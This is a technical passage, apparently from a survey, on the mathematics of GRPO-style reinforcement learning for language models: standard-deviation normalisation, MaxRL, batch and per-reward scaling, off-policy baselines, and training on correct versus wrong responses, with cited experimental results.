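| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.38 / −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so the direction of that group's update stays the same. But it changes how much the group counts relative to other groups, and therefore which prompts training improves first.

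### The update from one group

Suppose k of the G responses are correct, so that M = k/G. Let s₊ be the average score function of the correct responses and s₋ that of the wrong ones. The divided advantage is (1−M)/σ for a correct response and −M/σ for a wrong one. Correct responses make up a share M of the group and wrong ones a share 1−M, so the group's update is

M · (1−M)/σ · s₊ − (1−M) · M/σ · s₋ = [M(1−M)/σ] · (s₊ − s₋) = σ · (s₊ − s₋)

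The last step uses the variance of 0/1 rewards, σ² = M(1−M). Without the division, the update is σ²·(s₊ − s₋). Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng had already written both updates in this form in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025).

Dividing by the standard deviation raises the multiplier for a group with one correct answer in eight from 44% to 66% of the multiplier for an evenly split group. GRPO still gives evenly split groups the largest multiplier.

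Bay and Yearick go further and describe σ as exactly the size of the update. This is true in their one-parameter model because s₊ − s₋ always equals 1, but in a large network the length of this contrast varies. If all eight score functions are equally long and at right angles to each other, the contrast is longer for a lopsided group, such as one with a single correct response, because averaging removes less noise from the smaller side. The longer contrast offsets the smaller σ, so every mixed group produces a GRPO update of the same length. σ measures the strength of the part of the update that survives averaging over many groups.

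### The objective with large groups

For a prompt with success rate p, the average of s₊ − s₋ is ∇p/[p(1−p)]. In a very large group, σ is close to √(p(1−p)). The average update is therefore ∇p without the division, and with it

√(p(1−p)) · ∇p/[p(1−p)] = ∇p/√(p(1−p)) = ∇(2·arcsin√p)

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reach the same result by differentiating 2·arcsin√p directly. Statisticians have long used this function to transform observed proportions, because the transformed values have nearly the same sampling variance whatever the true proportion is.

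Raising a success rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.020 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 1% to 2% or from 98% to 99% adds 0.083. A prompt that the policy solves 5% or 95% of the time has 2.3 times the weight of one it solves half the time.

Bay and Yearick applied these weights to the recorded success rates on Big-Math. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it.

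The effect is much weaker in the small groups that training uses. A mixed group of eight has a σ between 0.33 and 0.50. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that the division therefore can't favour one mixed group over another by more than a factor of 1.51. By the binomial formula, the division raises the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate by a factor of 1.33 relative to one at 50%, well short of 2.3. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the extreme prompts' share of the gradient rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

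### Bias or choice of objective

Liu and colleagues, who introduced Dr. GRPO, call the extra weight a question-level difficulty bias. If the goal is the highest average success rate, an extra correct answer should count the same on every prompt, so dividing by the standard deviation gives a biased estimate of the gradient. The extra weight on easy prompts is especially hard to justify, because a prompt with a 95% success rate has only five percentage points left to gain but gets as much extra weight as a prompt at 5%.

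Dividing by the standard deviation σ also doesn't correct errors in the group mean. When training drops unanimous groups, every remaining group of eight has a mean of at least 0.125, which is too high if the true success rate is 5%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by σ rescales the resulting error in the advantages without removing it.

The main argument for the division is that the gradient of the raw success rate is very small on hard prompts. In the two-response example, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 took about 1,013 units of training time with exact gradients, while following the gradient of 2·arcsin√p took 63. Part of that gain comes from larger steps, but with the learning rate halved so that both methods take equal steps at p = 0.5, it still took only 126. Sampling limits the benefit, because at p = 0.001 more than 99% of groups of eight contain no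 correct answer.

Bay and Yearick's simulation shows the same tendency. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each prompt in the simulation had its own parameter, so improving on one never lowered the success rate on another, as it can in a real model, where prompts share parameters. The division also made every update larger.

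Both objectives have the same maximum if the policy can solve every prompt. Davis and Recht compare the dispute to arguing over two standard loss functions for classification, which usually lead to similar classifiers. They expect the best choice to vary by task, and see no reason to prefer any transformation to p itself. Using p seems right as a default. A developer who cares most about the hardest problems has a reason to choose another objective, but the arcsine is an odd choice because it gives the easiest problems just as much extra weight. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's update by 1−M removes the extra weight on easy prompts and changes the objective to arcsin√p + √(p(1−p)).

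The division also makes the reward's part of the update independent of the reward's scale. If a reward model's scores double, σ doubles too and the advantages stay the same. This is convenient in RLHF, where the scale depends on when reward-model training stopped. When the KL penalty is in the loss, β then weighs the penalty against reward measured in standard deviations rather than in its original units. With 0/1 rewards, σ is never above 0.5, so dropping the division at least halves the reward's part and has the same effect as at least doubling β.

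Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that this invariance makes training robust to a bad checker. When Hou flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, a 1-billion-parameter model kept 91% of its usual improvement in one run and 106% in another. Random flips turn an expected reward of p into 0.8p + 0.1, and Hou argues that GRPO cancels both the shift and the shrinkage exactly. The experiment is reassuring, but this explanation is incomplete. GRPO cancels the shift, but it doesn't cancel the shrinkage exactly because flips also add variance. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, σ rises from 0.22 to 0.35 in a large group, and the average update falls by half, compared with only 20% without the division.

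### Dividing by the mean

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward instead:

A_i = (R_i − M)/M

When one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 7 and each wrong answer gets −1. When seven are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.14. The table gives the number that multiplies s₊ − s₋ in a group of eight for different numbers of correct answers. It also gives the objective that training optimizes when groups are very large. Davis and Recht derive the version that divides by the variance.

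| Divide by | 1 correct | 4 correct | 7 correct | Large-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Dr. GRPO) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | p |
| σ (GRPO) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2·arcsin√p |
| σ² | 1 | 1 | 1 | log[p/(1−p)] |
| M (MaxRL) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | log p |

Supervised training usually maximises log p, which weights each prompt by 1/p. With G responses, MaxRL's exact average weight is [1 − (1−p)^(G−1)]/p. For groups of eight, this is close to 7 on the hardest prompts and 2 at p = 0.5, so MaxRL shifts weight towards hard prompts much more than GRPO does. Larger groups bring the weight closer to 1/p, so sampling more responses changes MaxRL's objective as well as reducing its noise.

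The reason for choosing log p is disputed. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls it the principled objective whenever answers are either right or wrong, and treats the expected reward as a first-order approximation to it. Davis and Recht argue, in effect, that maximum likelihood has a natural meaning here only if each prompt has a single correct response. They find no rigorous justification for the logarithm when a prompt has many correct responses, as most maths problems do.

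The experiments favour MaxRL, especially when a user can sample many answers and check them. In one, a tiny model learned to find routes through mazes from a million examples. MaxRL with four responses per maze did better than undivided RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. On a fixed set of school maths problems, MaxRL learned more slowly at first, overtook the other two after about 30 passes through the data, and finished higher.

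With Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four maths benchmarks. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that GRPO's extra weight on easy prompts may contribute to its loss of variety, but this remains a conjecture. MaxRL applies only to 0/1 rewards, so it can't be used directly in most RLHF.

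### Noise in graded scores

With 0/1 rewards, σ can't be tiny unless it is zero, but with scores from a reward model it can. Suppose seven answers score 0.50 and one scores 0.51. The mean is 0.50125 and σ is 0.0033, so the top answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones gets the same advantages. (Code that computes σ with G−1 in place of G gives 2.47 and −0.35 in both cases.) Without the division, the advantages in the first group would be 0.009 and −0.001, and the group would barely affect the policy.

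If the 0.01 is a real difference in quality, the division amplifies a useful signal. A policy learns slowly from a reward model that ranks answers accurately but scores them too close together, and GRPO would largely correct for this. If the eight answers are equally good and the 0.01 is an error, the division amplifies the error just as much. The group's rewards alone aren't enough to tell which case applies. As a policy improves and its answers to a prompt become similar in quality, a larger share of the remaining spread is likely to be error.

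*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives an example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Both groups get the same advantages after dividing by the standard deviation. In the paper's test on open-ended tasks, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed factor of 6 raised the reward faster than GRPO's scaling did, and to a higher peak.

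Li and colleagues found a worse failure when training models to recommend films, books and music in response to Reddit requests. One of their rewards was the share of people in the thread who had named a suggested title. If one list in a group includes a title that one person out of 40 named, and no other list scores, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the title. With this reward and per-group scaling, a run on Llama-3.2-3B collapsed after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with the same reward and scaling once they controlled the length of the lists, so they treat the problem as a worst case.

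Dividing by σ can also distort a graded reward that contains no errors. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events, using rewards that are highest on average for an honest probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the policy's forecasts all lie near 0.7, and the reward is minus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Raising a forecast slightly increases the reward by 0.6 per unit if the event happens and reduces it by 1.4 per unit if it doesn't. These effects cancel on average, since 0.7·0.6 = 0.3·1.4. But the spread of rewards within the group is also proportional to 0.6 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so dividing by it makes the increase and the reduction the same size. Because the increase occurs 70% of the time, training then pushes the forecasts towards certainty.

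The results fit this arithmetic. With two scoring rules, dividing by the standard deviation made the model's probabilities steadily worse and too extreme, while the share of outcomes it predicted correctly stayed about the same.

### The batch's standard deviation

One remedy is to divide every advantage in the batch by the same number. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The simpler one samples one response per prompt, subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The other samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean, then normalises over the batch.

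Dividing by the batch's standard deviation leaves the relative weights of the prompts in a batch unchanged. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.3, the answer that scored 0.51 gets an advantage of 0.03. The step size still varies over training. As more groups become unanimous, the batch's standard deviation shrinks, which enlarges the advantages in the remaining mixed groups.

The problem with dividing by σ is that noise gets as much influence as a clear difference in quality. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7 ≈ 2.65, however small σ is. This contradicts one of Hu and colleagues' objections to GRPO, that the advantage could explode when σ is close to zero.

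In an RLHF experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Hu and colleagues compared several methods on a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. REINFORCE++ with one response per prompt scored 46.7, GRPO with four scored 46.8 and RLOO with four scored 44.6. GRPO's reward rose quickly, but so did its KL divergence, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. The benchmark scores don't show any resulting harm, and RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored lower than GRPO.

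On maths problems where the model could run Python, the version with a group mean averaged 24.10%, compared with 22.58% for GRPO. That version also replaced GRPO's K3 penalty with half the squared log ratio, which has the correct KL gradient, so the scaling may not be responsible for the gain. The difference was largest after training on only 30 competition problems, far fewer than normal. In a single attempt, GRPO solved 95% of those problems and none of the next year's, while batch scaling solved 71% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts, GRPO solved 0.4% of the next year's problems and batch scaling solved 40%.

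Li and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using 0/1 rewards and ten combinations of model and dataset. Per-group scaling gave better recommendations in six combinations and batch scaling in four. The difference was below 0.6 percentage points in nine of them, and in the tenth per-group scaling was ahead by 1.2 points.

### Several rewards at once

Many training runs add up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that if GRPO normalises only the sum, a reward with a large variance can dominate the others, regardless of the weights the developer intended.

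*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second problem. Suppose each group has two responses, scored with two 0/1 rewards. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −1 and 1, although the better response earns only one reward in the first group and both in the second. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then normalises over the batch. Before that last step, the advantages are −1 and 1 for the first group and −2 and 2 for the second.

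They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% result is the strongest evidence for dividing by σ. The likely cause is that the format reward has a smaller range than the correctness reward. When all the tool calls in a group are equally wrong, only the format reward varies, and dividing by σ scales up those small differences to match those in other groups. Without the division, the larger differences in groups that vary in correctness outweigh them. Normalising each reward separately corrects the mismatch in range directly.

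GDPO also did better than GRPO on maths with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the limit less often. (It scored 29.8% before training, when 91.5% of its answers were over the limit.)

Normalising each reward separately doesn't determine which reward matters most. Halving the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit, because short answers were much easier to learn than correct ones. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO's AIME score rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

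GDPO has the same weakness with noise, but separately for each reward. A nearly constant reward that varies only by error has as much influence as an informative one. Experience with the method is mixed. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, has a chapter on GDPO titled "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

### Ablations and current practice

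With a single 0/1 reward, the choice of divisor often makes little difference. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on school maths problems for 80 steps with groups of eight. Standard GRPO solved 52.6% in one run, and Dr. GRPO solved 52.9% and 54.4% in two. Four variants, including Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, averaged between 49.7% and 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length, so its small lead can't be attributed to the standard deviation alone. *ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and by the standard deviation, though its early runs were not a controlled comparison.

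This is expected for groups of eight, at least with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, because σ varies so little between mixed groups. The effect of the division should be easier to see in larger groups. In a group of 128, σ can be as low as 0.09, and the division can give one mixed group 5.7 times the weight of another. MaxRL's advantage in the mazes was clearest in runs that used groups of up to this size.

Some runs do show large gaps. In the RAGEN-2 experiments, unfiltered GRPO succeeded about three times as often as Dr. GRPO on FrozenLake, although the two tied on Sokoban. Those runs included a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which both have more relative influence when the advantages are smaller, as they are without the division. Retuning their coefficients might have closed much of the gap.

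Developers of large models have not settled on one method. According to Liu and colleagues in *GDPO*, DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues list Mistral among the developers that scale over the batch. Hu and colleagues report that ScaleRL, a large-scale study of reinforcement-learning methods, found batch scaling only "slightly superior" to GRPO's scaling in efficiency and final performance.

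## When the baseline changes what is learned

Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged. But training takes finite steps based on a few samples, and each step changes which responses the policy samples next. Two baselines with the same average gradient, and even the same gradient variance, can therefore produce different policies.

### One update with two baselines

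In the two-response example, B has reward 1, A has reward 0, and the policy samples B with probability 0.2. The variance-minimising baseline is 0.8. Baselines of −0.2 and 1.8 are equally far from it, so both give a variance of 0.16. The table shows one update of the parameter θ with a learning rate of 1.

| Baseline | Sampled response | Change in θ | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | A | −0.04 | 0.19 |
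| −0.2 | B | +0.96 | 0.40 |
| 1.8 | A | +0.36 | 0.26 |
| 1.8 | B | −0.64 | 0.12 |

With either baseline, θ rises by 0.16 on average and the new probability of B averages about 0.23, but later steps differ. The low baseline makes whichever response the policy sampled more likely, so a run that starts with several samples of A drifts towards A. The high baseline makes the sampled response less likely, so the same early samples raise the probability of B.

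In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call these behaviours committal and non-committal. They tested both on a problem with three responses worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that gave the best response less than 1% of the time. They used the natural policy gradient, which for this kind of policy divides each update by the probability of the sampled response. When the baseline was 0.5 below the variance-minimising value, some of the 15 runs settled on the response worth 0.7. When it was 0.5 above, every run reached the best response.

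Chung and colleagues prove that, in a problem with three responses, even the variance-minimising baseline can leave the policy stuck on the second-best response forever, while another baseline with higher variance always leads to the best one. This second baseline lies between the two highest rewards, so only the best response has a positive advantage. Nobody knows those two rewards in advance when training a language model, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable baseline.

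Early commitment is especially dangerous with the natural gradient. In the two-response example with a fixed baseline of −0.2 and a learning rate of 1, the policy has about a 31% chance of sampling A forever. Chung and colleagues simulated a similar problem with a baseline of −1 at three increasing learning rates, and the share of runs that ended on the worse response rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. The ordinary gradient is safer because, as Chung and colleagues prove, it eventually finds the better of two responses, although runs could stay stuck for a long time.

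The same pattern appeared in a simulated building with four rooms, where the agent had to pass goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 to reach one worth 1. Lower baselines made the policy settle sooner, and with the lowest baseline the agent reached no goal. With higher baselines, the agent earned more reward, but its policy never fully settled on the best route. None of these experiments used a language model.

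### How the expected reward prevents early commitment

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains why the expected reward works well as a baseline here. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, sampling one response t times in a row with the natural gradient raises its logit at least in proportion to t, so the total probability of all other responses shrinks exponentially. This is faster than 1/t, and any rate strictly faster than 1/t leaves a positive chance that the policy never samples another response.

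With the expected reward as the baseline, a response's advantage shrinks as its probability approaches 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a response has probability 0.99, its advantage is at most 0.01. Its logit then grows only like log t, where t is the number of steps, and the probability of the other responses falls no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the policy is certain to sample another response eventually.

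Mei and colleagues prove that the policy then converges to the best response with probability one, and that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Lower variance can't explain this, because the natural-gradient update has unbounded variance with or without the baseline.

Convergence can still be very slow. In a simulation with 20 responses, the policy began with 88% of its probability on a response with a reward of 0.95, and took about eight million updates to move to the best response, which had a reward of 0.97. The proofs also assume that the exact expected reward is known and that every response has its own logit in each situation, neither of which is true of a language model.

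### Responses from an older policy

Many runs train on responses from an older copy of the policy, μ. If the code doesn't correct for this with probability ratios, the score function no longer averages to zero, and the baseline contributes

−b · Σ_y μ(y|x) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) = b · ∇KL(μ ‖ π_θ)

to the average update. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out the consequence: a positive baseline pushes the policy away from μ and a negative one pulls it back.

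If μ gives B with probability m in the two-response example, the average update of θ is

m(1−p) − b(m−p)

When b equals the old policy's average reward m, the update is m(1−m) for every p, so the push towards B never weakens. When m = 0.2 and b = −0.2, the update is zero at p = 0.6, where the pull towards the old policy balances the push from the reward.

A reward model's scores contain an arbitrary offset, and a positive offset has the same effect as lowering the baseline by that amount. With a large positive offset, training on old samples mostly imitates the old policy. Subtracting the group mean prevents this, but setting the baseline a constant δ below the group mean brings back some imitation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this amounts to adding supervised training on all the old responses, right or wrong, with weight δ.

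Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study when the best policy, once reached, stays unchanged under further training on old samples. They prove that, for a broad class of updates, this requires either full-response probability ratios or a KL penalty in the reward together with the baseline β·log Z(x). The second option works because, at the best policy, the reward minus the KL penalty equals β·log Z(x) for every response, so subtracting the baseline makes every advantage zero, whichever policy generated the responses. The group mean of the penalised reward estimates this baseline.

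They also interpret a constant downward shift in the baseline as pessimism about responses the old policy rarely gave. With the shift, their performance guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, instead of every policy the model could represent.

Updates can be unbalanced even when the advantages add up to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) considers this problem in training that doesn't use the old policy's probabilities. Once the current policy gives good and bad responses very different log-probabilities, one group can dominate the loss.

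### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the uncorrected update with a baseline V. They prove that the outcome changes abruptly when V reaches the old policy's expected reward, V_μ. The theorem assumes exact average gradients and a separate logit for every response. Below the threshold, the policy converges to

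π(y) = max(μ(y)·(r(y) − V) − τ, 0) / (V_μ − V)

where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the old policy gives two correct responses with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.5, so that V_μ = 0.5 with 0/1 rewards.

| Baseline | First correct response | Second correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
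| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the baseline removes the wrong response from the policy first, then the less common correct one. When the baseline is below the threshold, the new policy's expected reward is never lower than the old policy's. At or above the threshold, the new policy usually keeps only one response, whose reward can be lower than the old policy's average. If training then samples from the new policy, it can't recover the lost responses. Repeated rounds reach the best reward only if the baseline is low enough, but a very low baseline slows progress.

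A simulation with 100 options matched the theory. The number of surviving options dropped abruptly to one when the baseline crossed the old policy's average reward of about 0.54.

Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, with rewards of 1 and −1 and eight responses per problem. They updated the policy that generated the responses only once every 250 steps. The baseline was the mean reward for each problem's eight responses, plus a shift δV. Training accuracy tended to improve as δV approached zero from below, but accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed when δV was zero or above. All seven Llama runs with δV = 0 collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable.

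The theorem predicted where the collapse would begin, but not its form. A policy that keeps a single correct response would score perfectly on that prompt, yet the language models became worse even on their training problems. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the loss of diversity across prompts. Le Roux and colleagues offer a more direct explanation. Without probability ratios, training can keep lowering the log-probability of an old wrong response indefinitely, and the growing changes to the parameters damage the model. This rarely happens with fresh samples, because the model seldom generates a response again once it has become unlikely.

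In experiments with old samples, Arnal and colleagues found that asymmetric REINFORCE learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, though they call for further tests. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found a smaller advantage. Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven maths benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4%, but GRPO did better on the AMC and both AIME competitions.

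### Weakening the push on wrong responses

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR) trains on wrong responses without lowering their probability indefinitely. A correct response keeps its full weight, while a wrong response is weighted by the probability ratio π_θ/μ, capped at 1. As the policy becomes less likely to give a wrong response, this ratio approaches zero, and so does the response's effect on training. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this keeps the objective bounded above, whereas any fixed minimum weight on wrong responses leaves it unbounded.

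"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" (TOPR) compares ways of training Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own solutions to school maths problems. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its answers were invalid. PPO soon stopped improving because most samples had passed its clipping limits. TOPR kept improving. Training only on the correct solutions was stable but substantially less accurate, so the wrong solutions contained useful information.

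The baseline controls how much the two kinds of response count. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a baseline c, each correct response has weight 1−c and each wrong one 1+c. If a share p of the responses is correct, their effective share is

p(1−c) / [p(1−c) + (1−p)(1+c)]

With the average reward, 2p−1, as the baseline, correct responses always carry 50% of the total weight. For data that is half correct, Arnal and colleagues' shift of −0.1 raises their share to 55%. TOPR did best when the share was only 10–20%, which for the same data means a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, well above the average reward. The two results are consistent if TOPR's taper limits the damage from wrong responses and so makes it safe to give them more weight. The best baseline for old samples therefore depends on whether the rest of the algorithm limits that damage.

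Le Roux and colleagues also changed the data directly, by keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones. After several rounds of training, the model reached 79.6% on GSM8K, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method worked less well early in training on harder problems, where correct solutions were scarce.

### Training on successes or failures alone

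With 0/1 rewards, a baseline of 0 means only correct responses affect the policy, and a baseline of 1 means only wrong ones do. When responses are sampled from the current policy, both baselines give the same average gradient. Any difference in the results must come from sampling noise, taking several updates on one batch, or the optimiser.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems in both ways. Each cell shows accuracy with one attempt, then the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

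| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100 |
| Successes only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100 |
| Both, successes at one-tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |

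Training on failures alone raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as the standard methods did, without reducing the number of problems the model could solve in many attempts. Training on successes alone reduced that number. The MATH figures are better evidence than the AIME figures because AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 percentage points at 256 attempts is a single problem.

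Zhu and colleagues explain this by how updates affect individual tokens. Reinforcing a token from a correct response lowers the logits of all other tokens, including those that would start a different correct solution. Penalizing a token from a wrong response raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, which preserves the model's existing preferences among them. These penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

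Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that whether a model can learn from only successful or only failed responses depends on the model. On a maths-trained Qwen model, training on either kind alone improved the reward, but using both worked better. On a model already trained on another model's reasoning, either kind alone lowered it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on only successes taught the model to guess answers without reasoning, and training on only failures eventually produced garbled text.

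There is little evidence beyond maths and code. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions and found that training on failures alone improved the reward quickly, while training on successes alone improved it only a little. As in the maths experiments, successes lowered entropy and shortened responses, while failures kept entropy higher and lengthened responses.

*EntroPIC* (2025) states, as a mathematical result, that training on successes lowers entropy and training on failures raises it. This can't be true of exact average gradients in general, because for any one prompt both kinds of training move the policy in the same direction on average.

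### Finding a balance

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the optimiser causes part of the difference. Each sampled response slightly changes the logits of all the tokens the policy didn't choose. These side effects cancel if the advantages add up to zero. Otherwise, the logits of very unlikely tokens shift slightly, down if successes dominate and up if failures do. Adam rescales the gradient for each parameter, so it can turn these tiny shifts into updates of ordinary size. Too much weight on failures then raises the probability of tokens unrelated to the task.

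They tested different balances by multiplying the negative advantages by a constant, using models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software tasks. Entropy collapsed when successes had extra weight and rose when failures did, but too much weight on failures stopped the model from learning, particularly at the smaller size. They chose a multiplier of 2 to 3.3 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.25 for a 32-billion-parameter one. In Tang, Zhan and colleagues' maths experiments, a multiplier of 2 gave the best validation results.

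Multiplying the negative advantages doesn't fully isolate the effect of the balance between positive and negative advantages, because it also gives easier prompts more weight. By Decugis and colleagues' formula, a multiplier of 2 gives a prompt with success rate p a weight of 1+p in the average gradient.

Entropy is an imperfect guide to the right balance. In these runs, higher entropy did not mean more varied answers, and lower entropy did not mean faster learning. Decugis and colleagues use it mainly as a warning sign. They recommend starting with balanced updates and giving failures more weight only if entropy collapses.
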